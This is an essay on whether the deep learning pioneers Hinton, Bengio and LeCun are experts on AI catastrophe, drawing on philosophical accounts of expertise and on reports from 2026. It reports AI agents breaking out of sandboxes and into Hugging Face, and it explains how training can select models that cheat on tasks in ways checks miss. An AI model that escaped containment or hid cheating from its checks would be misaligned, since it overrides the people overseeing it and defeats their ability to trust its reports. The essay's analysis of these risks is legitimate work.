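# Does Advancing Machine Learning Make Someone an Expert on AI Catastrophe?

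## The deep learning pioneers and what they say about AI catastrophe

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's artificial intelligence (AI). Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could kill everyone or escape human control, while LeCun says he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, counts LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the technology's risks.

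The split matters because people often judge how dangerous a technology is by asking those who built it. By that rule, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun should be among the best people alive to ask about AI, yet they give opposite answers.

### What the pioneers built

Deep learning is a way to get a computer to do a task without writing out the steps. When the Association for Computing Machinery announced the award, it used the example of labeling pictures of cats (ACM, 2019). A learning algorithm extracts the patterns that connect an image's pixels to the label "cat" from examples, without anyone programming in a description of a cat.

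In deep learning, an artificial neural network does the learning. It consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the answer to the next layer. Changing the weights changes what the network computes. "Deep" means that the network has many layers.

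Training is the search for good weights. The network makes a guess, and the algorithm measures how wrong the guess was; call that error E. For each weight w, it then works out how much E would rise or fall if w changed slightly, a quantity that mathematicians write as ∂E/∂w. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this over many examples improves the guesses. The hard part is computing ∂E/∂w for every weight without an enormous amount of arithmetic. Backpropagation does this by starting from the error at the output and working backwards, layer by layer, towards the input.

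People most often associate Hinton with backpropagation. In a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, he showed that a network using the algorithm could discover its own internal representations of data, which let it solve problems that researchers had thought out of reach. ACM credits him with that demonstration, not with being the algorithm's sole inventor, and credits LeCun with proposing an early version. Hinton also had a large part in the result that convinced the rest of the field. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a competition to recognise objects in photographs.

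Bengio is best known for his work on language. His 2000 paper *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* described a network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that people use in similar ways get similar embeddings, so what the network learns about one word helps it with related words. His group later introduced a form of attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to the parts of a text most relevant to its current step. Today's chatbots use both embeddings and attention.

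LeCun developed convolutional neural networks in the 1980s. Such a network runs the same small detector over every part of an image, so once it learns to detect an edge in one corner it can do so anywhere, and it needs far fewer weights. According to ACM, he was the first to train such a system on images of handwritten digits.

The award citation describes all this work together as "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". The three researchers' careers also overlap. LeCun did postdoctoral work under Hinton and worked alongside Bengio at Bell Labs from the early 1990s, and he and Bengio later co-directed a research programme on learning in machines and brains. So the disagreement about catastrophe is between insiders from the same research community who know each other's work.

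They also have a history of being right when most of their colleagues were wrong. Neural networks were in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work in 1972, and he recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that people thought he was "completely crazy" to work on them. LeCun said in the same article that experimental results, not theorems, won the sceptics over. Their record is impressive, but it covers one question, whether large neural networks would work.

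### What counts as AI catastrophe

The three men do not always mean the same thing by "risk." AI catastrophe here means AI causing human extinction, permanent loss of human control over the future, or harm on a comparable scale.

That bar is high, and many very bad events fall below it. Hinton expects what he calls a Chernobyl this year or next, such as an AI attack that causes a vast power cut or a hack that brings down the world's payment system for a week. He also thinks that people would recover from it, as 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026) reports from his interview with the Guardian, so it would be a disaster but not an AI catastrophe. In 2019, LeCun worried that governments might use AI to track people and that companies might ignore bias in their algorithms, and these harms also fall below the bar. He is not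 worried about extinction or about AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) going rogue, but he has never claimed that AI is harmless.

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or do it better or more cheaply. AI safety research studies whether AI systems will do what people intend, and how to prevent or limit harm when they do not. The two can overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. But every technical accomplishment ACM listed for the three men's award, from backpropagation to the work on handwritten digits, is capabilities research.

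Bengio has since moved into AI safety. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build advanced AI that people can trust. The governments of Canada and Germany jointly gave it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*.

### What each of them says now

Hinton gave his most widely reported judgment of the risk on 9 September 2026, on the BBC programme Newsnight. The day before, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked Hinton whether he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was greater than 10%. He said that nobody knows how to estimate it and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10%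 Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He also called it very foolish to assume that the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

Hinton's answer was a bit looser than the headlines suggested. He accepted 10% as a figure that a reasonable person could hold, but he did not endorse "greater than". A month later he gave the Guardian a range of 10% to 20% for human extinction over the coming decades, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). The two answers cover different periods, and taken literally, the bottom of the range would put all the risk in the first ten years. He almost certainly doesn't intend that much precision. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying on CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making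 a wild guess". He told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and wanted only to convey that the risk is serious, comparing it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into.

Hinton does not consider himself a doomer, either. He told the Guardian that AI could still bring a wonderful future, but that humanity might have been better off never developing it, as Mediafax reported in *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

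Bengio's warnings focus more on loss of control. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that developers were making AI systems increasingly powerful without the equivalent of a steering wheel or a brake (Sharma, 2026, *Davos 2026*). In March he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". On 15 September he told AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI, and that in the longer term, once AI no longer needs people to act in the physical world, "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity". According to The Straits Times, which carried the interview, he immediately acknowledged that this was an extreme. He put no percentage on it. By 24 November he was saying that the world is racing towards huge dangers, and *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (CBS News, 2026) described him as worried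 that society isn't ready for what is coming.

These warnings are about future systems. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which assesses what researchers know about AI's risks. Its 2026 edition concluded that the systems now in use are not capable of taking control of humanity.

In the interview that Fortune published on 1 October 2026, LeCun said he was not worried about extinction and had "zero concerns" about that year's run of incidents with rogue agents. In the best-known incident, that July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hinton compared the summer's incidents to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and saw them as a warning of worse to come. Bengio considers agents that can get past security barriers the central threat. LeCun blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes (the sealed environments meant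 to contain such agents) and called the incidents "totally preventable". He also said it is destructive for the heads of AI companies to tell the public that AI can kill everyone. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, now has his own company, AMI Labs.

### Who changed his mind

Hinton and Bengio have not always talked like this. In 2019, when *Neural Net Worth* surveyed the three laureates' concerns about AI, Hinton brought up the misuse of autonomous weapons. Bengio said that human-level AI might take "a very long time", and LeCun said that machines were still "very, very stupid", with less common sense than a house cat. Nobody in the article mentioned extinction, but that is weak evidence of their views because the article was mainly about a prize. Bengio has since taken back his remark about timing. He now says that researchers expected human-level AI in decades or centuries and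 that it might be only a few years away.

Hinton and Bengio both changed their public stance on AI risk in 2023, while LeCun has not changed his. Hinton left Google that year, after more than a decade there, to speak freely about the risks. He first put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10%, then raised the figure a year later. Bengio signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In September 2026 he told AFP that people like him had been expecting the present trouble "for a long time", which seems inconsistent with what he said in 2019.

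| | Contribution | Latest verdict on catastrophe | Changed his mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Showed what networks could learn through backpropagation (1986) | 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate" (September 2026); 10–20% over the coming decades (October 2026) | Yes, in 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Neural language model with word embeddings (2000) | Humanity is "losing control", and its destruction is one possible extreme (September 2026); the world is racing towards huge dangers (November 2026) | Yes, in 2023 |
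| Yann LeCun | Convolutional neural networks (1980s) | Not worried "at all" about extinction (October 2026) | No |

The three pioneers' statements aren't perfectly comparable. Hinton answered a question about everyone dying by a certain date, while Bengio talks mostly about control and gives no odds. Still, LeCun's view is far from both of theirs on any reading.

### Whether building AI makes someone an expert on its dangers

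Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, has attacked Hinton's 10% figure because no research supports it. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said on The Ezra Klein Show, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, and that Nvidia profits from fast AI development. That is a fair reply, but it means the 10% is Hinton's own judgment rather than the result of a calculation. LeCun's confidence is also a judgment, and his record is much like Hinton's.

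There are four main answers to whether advancing machine learning makes someone an expert on AI catastrophe, meaning someone whose views on it other people have good reason to defer to. Some hold that it does, because those who can push a field forward understand it best and the dangers of AI are part of the field. Others say that skill in building AI does not carry over, because what a technology will do to the world over decades is a different subject from how to make it work. A third possibility is that builders are experts on part of the question, such as what AI systems can do and how they might fail, and laymen on the rest. The bleakest answer is that nobody is an expert yet, because nobody has had the chance to make judgments about AI catastrophe and find out whether they were right.

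## The case that those who advance AI are the experts on its dangers

The claim that the builders of AI are the experts on its dangers depends on what an expert is. The account that suits the claim best comes from the philosopher Michel Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* (2019), which defines an expert in a domain as someone who can advance knowledge in it. A domain is a body of questions, such as chemistry or physiology. If this research-based account is right, whether Hinton, Bengio or LeCun is an expert on AI depends much more on whether he can advance the subject than on how well he explains it to the public.

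### What makes someone an expert

The main rival view starts from what experts do for other people. The philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that an expert in a domain can pass on special knowledge or skill to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems in that domain that they couldn't solve alone. David Coady, also a philosopher, more simply calls an expert "someone laypeople can go to in order to receive accurate answers to their questions".

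To play this role, Goldman says, a person must have more true beliefs about the domain than most people do, and fewer false ones. He also sets a minimum number of true beliefs, because being the best-informed person in an ignorant crowd isn't enough. Coady sees no need for a minimum. Croce illustrates the difference with Emma, who belongs to a closed community whose leader claims to heal the sick by spiritual power. She reads an introductory medical textbook and challenges him. Coady can call Emma an expert in medicine within that community, since the others would do well to ask her, but Goldman can't, because she falls short of his minimum.

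Croce, like Coady, rejects the requirement that experts have fewer false beliefs than other people. A herbalist who suspends judgment on all of conventional medicine has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug, while the oncologists testing it may have several. Anyone who wanted to know about the drug would still ask the oncologists. So a few mistakes don't disqualify an expert. This supports the case for pioneers such as Bengio, who has taken back what he said in 2019 about how far off human-level AI was.

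Croce next argues against the idea that true beliefs are enough to make someone an expert. Denny is a ski instructor with an extraordinary memory, and his lazy brother has to pass a licensing exam in physiology. The examiners hand out a list of 10,000 questions, from which a computer will pick 100. Denny memorises the whole list with the correct answers. During the exam his brother sends him screenshots, and Denny sends back the answers, getting five wrong on purpose to avoid suspicion. Denny now has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, and he has helped a layperson solve a problem the layperson couldn't solve alone. But he isn't an expert, because he doesn't understand any physiology.

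Croce therefore replaces true beliefs with understanding, which he takes to have three dimensions:

- **Breadth** is the ability to fit a true belief into a more comprehensive set of beliefs about the domain.
- **Depth** is how many propositions, and how many non-obvious connections between them, a person's network of beliefs contains.
- **Significance** is the ability to see why a belief matters, and not only that it is true.

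In deep learning, someone with Denny's memory could recite the rule for adjusting a network's weights. Someone with breadth can relate the rule to other ways of making a machine learn. Someone with depth can work out its consequences, such as why training stalls when the error signal shrinks as it passes back through many layers. Someone who grasps the rule's significance understands why the field changed once computers could calculate the adjustment for every weight efficiently.

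Croce requires an expert to understand the domain better than most people do and to have a set of research abilities, including thoroughness, creativity, courage, open-mindedness and self-scrutiny. He requires these abilities because talented people can understand a subject very well and never add to it, if they lack the curiosity to ask good questions or the perseverance to stay with one. He doesn't claim that his list is complete.

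He argues against Goldman and Coady with the example of Shyler, a chemist who makes and publishes discoveries but works alone, avoids people as far as she can and is bad at explaining things. She is obviously an expert in chemistry, but she can't help a layperson with a question. In another of his examples, a grandmother called Loren uses a vague memory of zoology to explain to her grandson how fish breathe, and nobody would call her an expert. So the ability to help laypeople is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise.

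This seems right about Shyler, but if experts needn't be able to help the public, then the public can know that someone is an expert without knowing how to use their expertise. Croce accepts this, and concludes that experts who can't teach would serve society better by sticking to research. A reader who wants to know whose word to take on AI catastrophe needs an expert who can also tell them something useful.

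### The argument in four lines

With the research-based account in hand, the case for the pioneers is short:

1. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun advanced the domain of deep learning.
2. Whoever can advance a domain is an expert in it.
3. Questions about AI catastrophe belong to that domain.
4. So Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are experts on AI catastrophe.

The first premise is very safe. The only complication is that Croce intends his account to cover knowledge and understanding, not practical skill like a pianist's or a footballer's. Much of deep learning is practical skill, such as getting a large network to train. But Hinton's demonstration that networks can discover their own internal representations was a finding about how learning works, and it settled a question researchers disputed. It therefore fits Croce's description of experts as advancing a domain by "offering true answers to the questions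 under dispute".

The second premise is the research-based account itself. On Goldman's account, the pioneers are also experts on neural networks, since they know far more about them than most people and can help others use them. The choice between the two accounts matters more for the people the research-based one leaves out. Coady would probably count as an expert a journalist who has spent ten years reading everything about AI risk and answers readers' questions accurately. Croce would not, unless the journalist could also add something new. So the research-based account is attractive to a builder who wants to dismiss critics who have never built anything.

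Without the third line, the bridging premise, the first two premises show only that the pioneers are experts on neural networks, which nobody disputes. Most critics attack the bridging premise by arguing that people who build AI are outside their field when they make claims about human extinction. But there are decent reasons to believe it, and LeCun and Bengio, who agree on little else here, have both given some.

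### Why the dangers might belong to the builders' domain

LeCun's best argument compares AI to jet engines, and he has made it in various forms since at least June 2023. That month he told a press event in Paris that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Turbojets later became extremely reliable. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

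LeCun gave the fullest version of this argument later that year in TIME's *Yann LeCun*. Anybody can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he said, but designing a reliable one "requires real talent and real expertise". Making airliners safe took decades of fine-tuning, and explaining how engineers did it would mean going deep into thermodynamics and mechanical engineering. He called people who say that AI is unsafe naive, especially "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world", after a writer known for warning that AI will kill everyone. He said they expect someone to switch on a superintelligent system without testing it, and the system to then take over. He compared this to putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without a test flight.

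The reasoning behind the analogy is roughly that safety is a feature of a design. To judge whether a design can be made safe, you have to know both what could go wrong with it and what engineers could do about it, and people learn the latter by building. On this view, whether AI will be safe is one of the questions about how to build it, so the people to ask are those who can answer the others.

Some of this is surely right. A disaster story that ignores how the machine works isn't worth much, and outsiders tend to underestimate how many problems engineers quietly solve. But the analogy has two flaws.

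TIME's editors pointed out one of them when they inserted a note into LeCun's answer saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made flying safe. Aviation could learn that way because each crash left other people alive to build better aircraft. An AI catastrophe might not leave anyone to try again. LeCun would presumably reply that the early failures of AI will be small and that engineers will learn from them. That may be so, but we can't infer it from jet engines, because no jet engine failure could have killed everyone.

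The other problem is worse for LeCun because it comes from his own premise. He told TIME that researchers haven't begun to solve the safety problem, since they don't yet have a good design for a superintelligent system. In May 2024, a departing OpenAI researcher called for urgent work on controlling such systems. LeCun replied that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat, as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces the same reply, which moves the aviation comparison back to 1925, when nobody could have made long-haul jets safe. "Nobody" included the best engine builders of the time, who were building piston engines. On LeCun's analogy, the people who built today's AI are in the same position, so it is strange that he is so sure.

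His remark about simply not building unsafe systems assumes that the people in charge will stop. In September 2026 workers at several AI companies were pressing their bosses for a pause, according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The companies had reasons to hesitate. OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public within a year, they feared that an agreement to slow down might break competition law, and Chinese rivals were close behind. No one can predict whether the companies will pause just from knowing how a neural network learns.

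Bengio supports the bridging premise because laboratory staff have access that the public lacks. On 9 September 2026, responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, he said that scientists at the leading laboratories usually notice a model's risks months before the public can use it, and that society needs to take their views seriously (CNBC, reported in 董, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, 2026). A month later, he told the laboratories' staff in an open letter, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026), that they have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does". Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, had already described the companies' internal and often private development of AI as a serious threat to society.

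Access alone doesn't make the bridging premise true, though. A government inspector with a login to the same unreleased model would see the same things without having advanced AI. Bengio's point helps the argument only if the builders also understand what they see better than the inspector does.

In a blog post of 11 September, Bengio warned that companies trying to fix misbehaving models may only be hiding the problem, by rewarding and selecting AIs that cheat without getting caught. This worry follows from the fact that training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Suppose that a model sometimes cheats on its tasks, and that the company runs a check that catches and penalises clumsy cheating. The model learns to stop cheating clumsily. But if it also cheats in ways that the check misses, those still earn a good score, so training strengthens them. The company ends up with a model that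 never fails the check, just as it would if the model had become honest. Whether AI escapes human control could depend on details like these, and someone who has trained models is much more likely to think of them than someone who hasn't.

This is the best support either man offers for the bridging premise. It concerns a danger that is partly a fact about deep learning, so some questions about AI catastrophe are also questions about deep learning, but it doesn't show that all of them are.

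### Whether builders are the calm ones

LeCun has also called it a simple fact that people terrified of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) are "rarely the people who actually build AI models". By May 2023 he was calling those who warned of severe and imminent danger from AI "professional scaremongers". Both remarks are quoted by jai, who wrote an article on experts' fears about AI and adapted it into a video script for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site.

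LeCun's point seems to be that knowledge calms people down. His argument relies on the bridging premise that building AI gives people special insight into catastrophe. Without that premise, builders' calm is no more telling than dentists' calm. If we grant it, the question is whether builders are in fact calm.

He was right that many of the frightened people of 2023 had never built a model. Taylor reports that in a survey at a Yale summit that June, 42% of 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. But fear among outsiders doesn't show that the builders were unafraid, and jai easily found frightened ones, including Hinton and Bengio. OpenAI had written that it would operate as if the risks were existential. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had said in 1951 that people should expect machines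 to take control at some stage.

By September 2026 LeCun's claim looked much weaker. Coxon was by any standard a builder of AI models, having spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from others who shared his alarm, most of whom worked at the leading companies or had recently left. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Anna Wang, of Anthropic's technical staff and formerly of Google DeepMind, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability for literal extinction but that humanity would need luck to come through at the current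 pace. The Irish Times, which spoke to a dozen employees at several companies, quoted the message "It's what we've all been saying" from an Anthropic group chat.

There are reasons to discount these statements somewhat. Hubinger works on safety, and so did Alex Turner, another of the nine, whose job at Google DeepMind was to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. People who take such jobs probably worried before they started. A newspaper looking for alarmed employees will also find them more easily than calm ones, who have less reason to talk. And LeCun said "rarely", which is a claim about proportions, so only a survey could refute it, not a list of nine people. The statements do show that working on the most advanced models doesn't reliably calm people down. Coxon's is hard to discount, because he helped to build the models and his job had nothing to do with safety.

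### Engineers and managers

Other technologies offer some evidence that the people who work most closely with a machine judge its dangers better than those further from it. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and wrote his own appendix to its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman questioned management's "fantastic faith in the machinery", since the lower figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

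The space shuttle's record supported the engineers. Two of its 135 missions, about 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew.

A record like that would justify trusting builders, but Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines complicate the lesson. NASA management again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, a risk more than thirty times lower than the estimate from the engineers at NASA, which was buying them. Technical knowledge seems to have helped people estimate the risk, but having built the engines may have made their estimates less accurate.

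The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a related pattern while studying how American engineers made nuclear missiles accurate. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he plotted how uncertain different people are about a technology. People who produce the knowledge about it are fairly uncertain, because they know what went into the tests. People committed to the technology who rely on it without producing that knowledge are the least uncertain. Outsiders who distrust the institution or back a competing technology are the most uncertain. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle of the curve the certainty trough.

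MacKenzie offered the curve as a sketch, and it doesn't fit every case. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who spent years among climate modellers, reported in 2005 that the modellers were sometimes less alert to their models' faults than scientists who compared the models with observations. In this they resemble the Rocketdyne engineers more than the engineers MacKenzie described.

If the trough does hold for AI, it gives a reason to listen when builders express doubts, and perhaps to be wary of confident people who only sell or use the technology. But the doubts typical of people who know a technology from the inside can lead to opposite conclusions about catastrophe. MacKenzie's engineers doubted whether missiles would work as well as the generals believed. LeCun has similar doubts about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He told TIME that they are "very far from perfect"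 and a detour on the road to real intelligence, and his calm about extinction rests partly on that view. Hinton and Bengio doubt whether anyone can control such systems, which leads them to the opposite conclusion.

The shuttle comparison also only partly fits, because Feynman's engineers could reason from test firings, damaged parts and two dozen successful flights. AI companies in 2026 also don't divide neatly into worried engineers and calm managers. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would slow down if its rivals did, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Coxon complained that executives choose their words in the press to "sound sensible" while saying more alarming things in private.

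### Past prizes and present ability

Even if we accept the bridging premise, the argument changes tense between its first two lines. The pioneers *advanced* deep learning, but for Croce an expert is someone who *can* advance a domain. He illustrates the difference with a case from Coady. An outstanding scholar has published dozens of important articles when a car accident leaves her unable to do research or take in new information. Her memory is intact, and she still understands her field far better than most people. But the field keeps developing, and Croce concludes that she can no longer contribute to it, so on his account she is no longer an expert.

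A Turing Award for work done decades ago is therefore weaker evidence of expertise than it seems. Nothing like the accident has happened to Hinton, Bengio or LeCun, and Croce's test is about capacity, so a researcher doesn't fail it merely by retiring. The new information is the worrying part of the analogy, because much of the most advanced work on AI now happens inside companies that keep it private, and an outsider can fall behind without any loss of mental ability. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Bengio works at a university and a non-profit. Bengio himself says that laboratory staff know of risks months before outsiders do, and those outsiders presumably include researchers as distinguished as he is.

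LeCun is still doing research, but on getting machines to learn the structure of the world by predicting what happens in video. In a 2026 conversation published in Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he said that this is much harder than learning from text, and that "if we can do video, we can do everything." That work may turn out to matter more than anything the big companies are doing, but it doesn't obviously make him an expert on agents built from language models, the systems that broke into Hugging Face and that he says he has no concerns about.

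If advancing AI is what makes someone an expert on its dangers, the researchers who train the newest models have the strongest claim today, and the public has never heard of most of them. Coxon, who is 27, would have had a better claim than any of the laureates the day before he resigned, but his claim would fade the longer he stayed away. That result is odd, though it may be right for questions about what the latest systems can do.

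Bengio's history raises a different difficulty. In his letter to laboratory staff, he says that for a long time he minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe, and that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told CBS News that he had focused on the good side of his work and should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier. Croce lists self-scrutiny among research abilities, and Bengio obviously had plenty of it in his work on neural networks, or he wouldn't have succeeded. By his own account, he had very little of it when it came to the dangers. He was advancing deep learning as fast as almost anyone alive during the years when he now thinks he was wrong about where it was heading.

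Bengio may have changed his mind about AI's dangers because he understood the technology well enough to be shocked by ChatGPT. But plenty of people without his understanding were alarmed before him, and in his letter he wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened to them. If his present view is right, his expertise in deep learning didn't lead him to it for decades, and if it is wrong, his expertise has misled him now. Either way, he was very good at advancing the field during a long period when he judged its dangers poorly, which is a problem for the view that the first ability brings the second.

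### An argument that serves all three alike

If every premise holds, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all experts on AI catastrophe for the same reason. LeCun can use the argument against Yudkowsky, who has no comparable record of building AI, and against the chief executives at Yale, but not against Hinton and Bengio, who shared his prize. The three men's equal credentials therefore give no reason to favour LeCun's calmer view, though what the public should conclude from such a sharp disagreement is a separate question.

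LeCun seems to have noticed the problem. In the TIME interview he says that many AI researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, "cannot imagine how to make those systems safe". He has thought about it for years and believes that designers can hard-wire objectives into a system so that it can't produce anything that breaks its guardrails. This is a better reason to listen to him than his prize, but it makes expertise depend on having a workable idea of how to make AI safe rather than on having built it.

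Bengio does at least as well on the new test. He now works on designing safe AI at LawZero, and he writes in his letter that he has "never been more confident" that there is a path to AI that stays under human control. But many people who never advanced deep learning could also pass the test if their ideas about safety were good enough. When the question is who can add to what people know about making AI safe, the research-based account still gives an answer, but the relevant domain is AI safety research. Choosing experts this way no longer relies on the bridging premise, and the work that won the 2018 Turing Award no longer qualifies anybody.

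## The case that skill in building AI does not carry over

Critics of the bridging premise often start from the fact that brilliant people can be incompetent outside their own subject. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne built a theory around this in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). He defines epistemic trespassers as people who have the competence to make good judgments in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack it.

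His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and didn't find these benefits. He accused them of fraud and careless science. Vitamin C manufacturers paid for his campaign promoting the vitamin and made fortunes selling supplements.

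Like Pauling, Hinton has a Nobel Prize and makes alarming claims outside the work that won it. That resemblance alone proves little, since plenty of scientists have been right about fields other than their own. To know whether the pioneers are in Pauling's position, we need to know what Pauling was missing.

### What a trespasser lacks

Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university department. An expert in a field has enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Like Croce, Ballantyne allows that experts can be wrong, as Isaac Newton often was. So Hinton and LeCun could both be experts on AI catastrophe even though at least one of them is badly wrong about it.

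Expertise requires both evidence and skills, so a trespasser can lack either or both. A chemist with views on vitamin C might never have read the clinical trials, or he might have read them all without knowing how a trial misleads when patients can guess which treatment they are getting. Ballantyne's account separates these two failings, which is one advantage it has over Croce's test of whether someone can advance a field.

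Ballantyne thinks it is often fine to investigate a question in someone else's field, but that problems start when people form confident opinions about it. Suppose a machine learning researcher is sure that no AI system could escape from a company's servers, then learns that computer security specialists have relevant evidence she has never seen. She may still be right, but she formed her opinion without some of the evidence she needed. Ballantyne argues that she should therefore be less confident unless she has a good defence.

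He contrasts this with a mechanic who knows two reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes several hours. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic can sensibly skip the slow one. The trespasser can't reason this way because she knows her question is a hybrid one, which calls for evidence or skills from more than one field.

Researchers facing a question outside their field have two honest options. They can acquire the missing expertise, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when he learned enough neuroscience to assess neuroscientists' claims that free will is an illusion. Or they can keep to questions that their own field can answer. Ballantyne also allows conditional claims. A machine learning researcher can say that *if* thieves can steal a model's weights, they can retrain it to drop its safeguards, and leave it to security specialists to say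 how likely the theft is.

### What trespassers say in their defence

Most people accused of trespassing would rather defend themselves than do either of these things. Ballantyne considers three defences and thinks all of them usually fail.

One defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this for astrology. Astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks, but he thinks these don't amount to a reliable method, so he feels free to ignore them. LeCun treats people like Yudkowsky in much the same way. But it is hard to recognise a worthless field reliably. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, objects that the astrology example will convince only those who already think astrology is useless. Anyone who dislikes religion or critical theory could dismiss it in the same way, perhaps using some psychology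 to explain its followers' beliefs as biases. This is a good objection, and it makes the defence even weaker than Ballantyne thought. LeCun may be right about Yudkowsky, but he needs an argument that someone who doesn't already agree with him could accept.

A trespasser might also argue that their own field has settled the matter. Ballantyne replies that someone with conclusive evidence should be able to explain why the debate continues. LeCun can't plausibly explain it by saying that Hinton and Bengio don't understand neural networks well enough to recognize such evidence.

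Ballantyne suspects that the most common defence is that the trespasser's skills transfer. Hinton and LeCun could say that they have spent their lives reasoning carefully about complicated systems, and that careful reasoning works anywhere. Psychologists have tested this kind of claim for over a century, with mixed results. In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. The experimenters explained to some of them how light bends at the water's surface, which makes the target appear to be somewhere it isn't. When the target's depth changed, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did.

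But the new task was almost identical to the old one. In a 1980 experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare, although both had the same underlying structure. Skills can also transfer when they shouldn't. Experimenters included this question among ordinary school mathematics problems: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, so how old is the captain? About three quarters of the pupils gave a number. One who answered 36 explained that this was the kind of thing you do in such problems.

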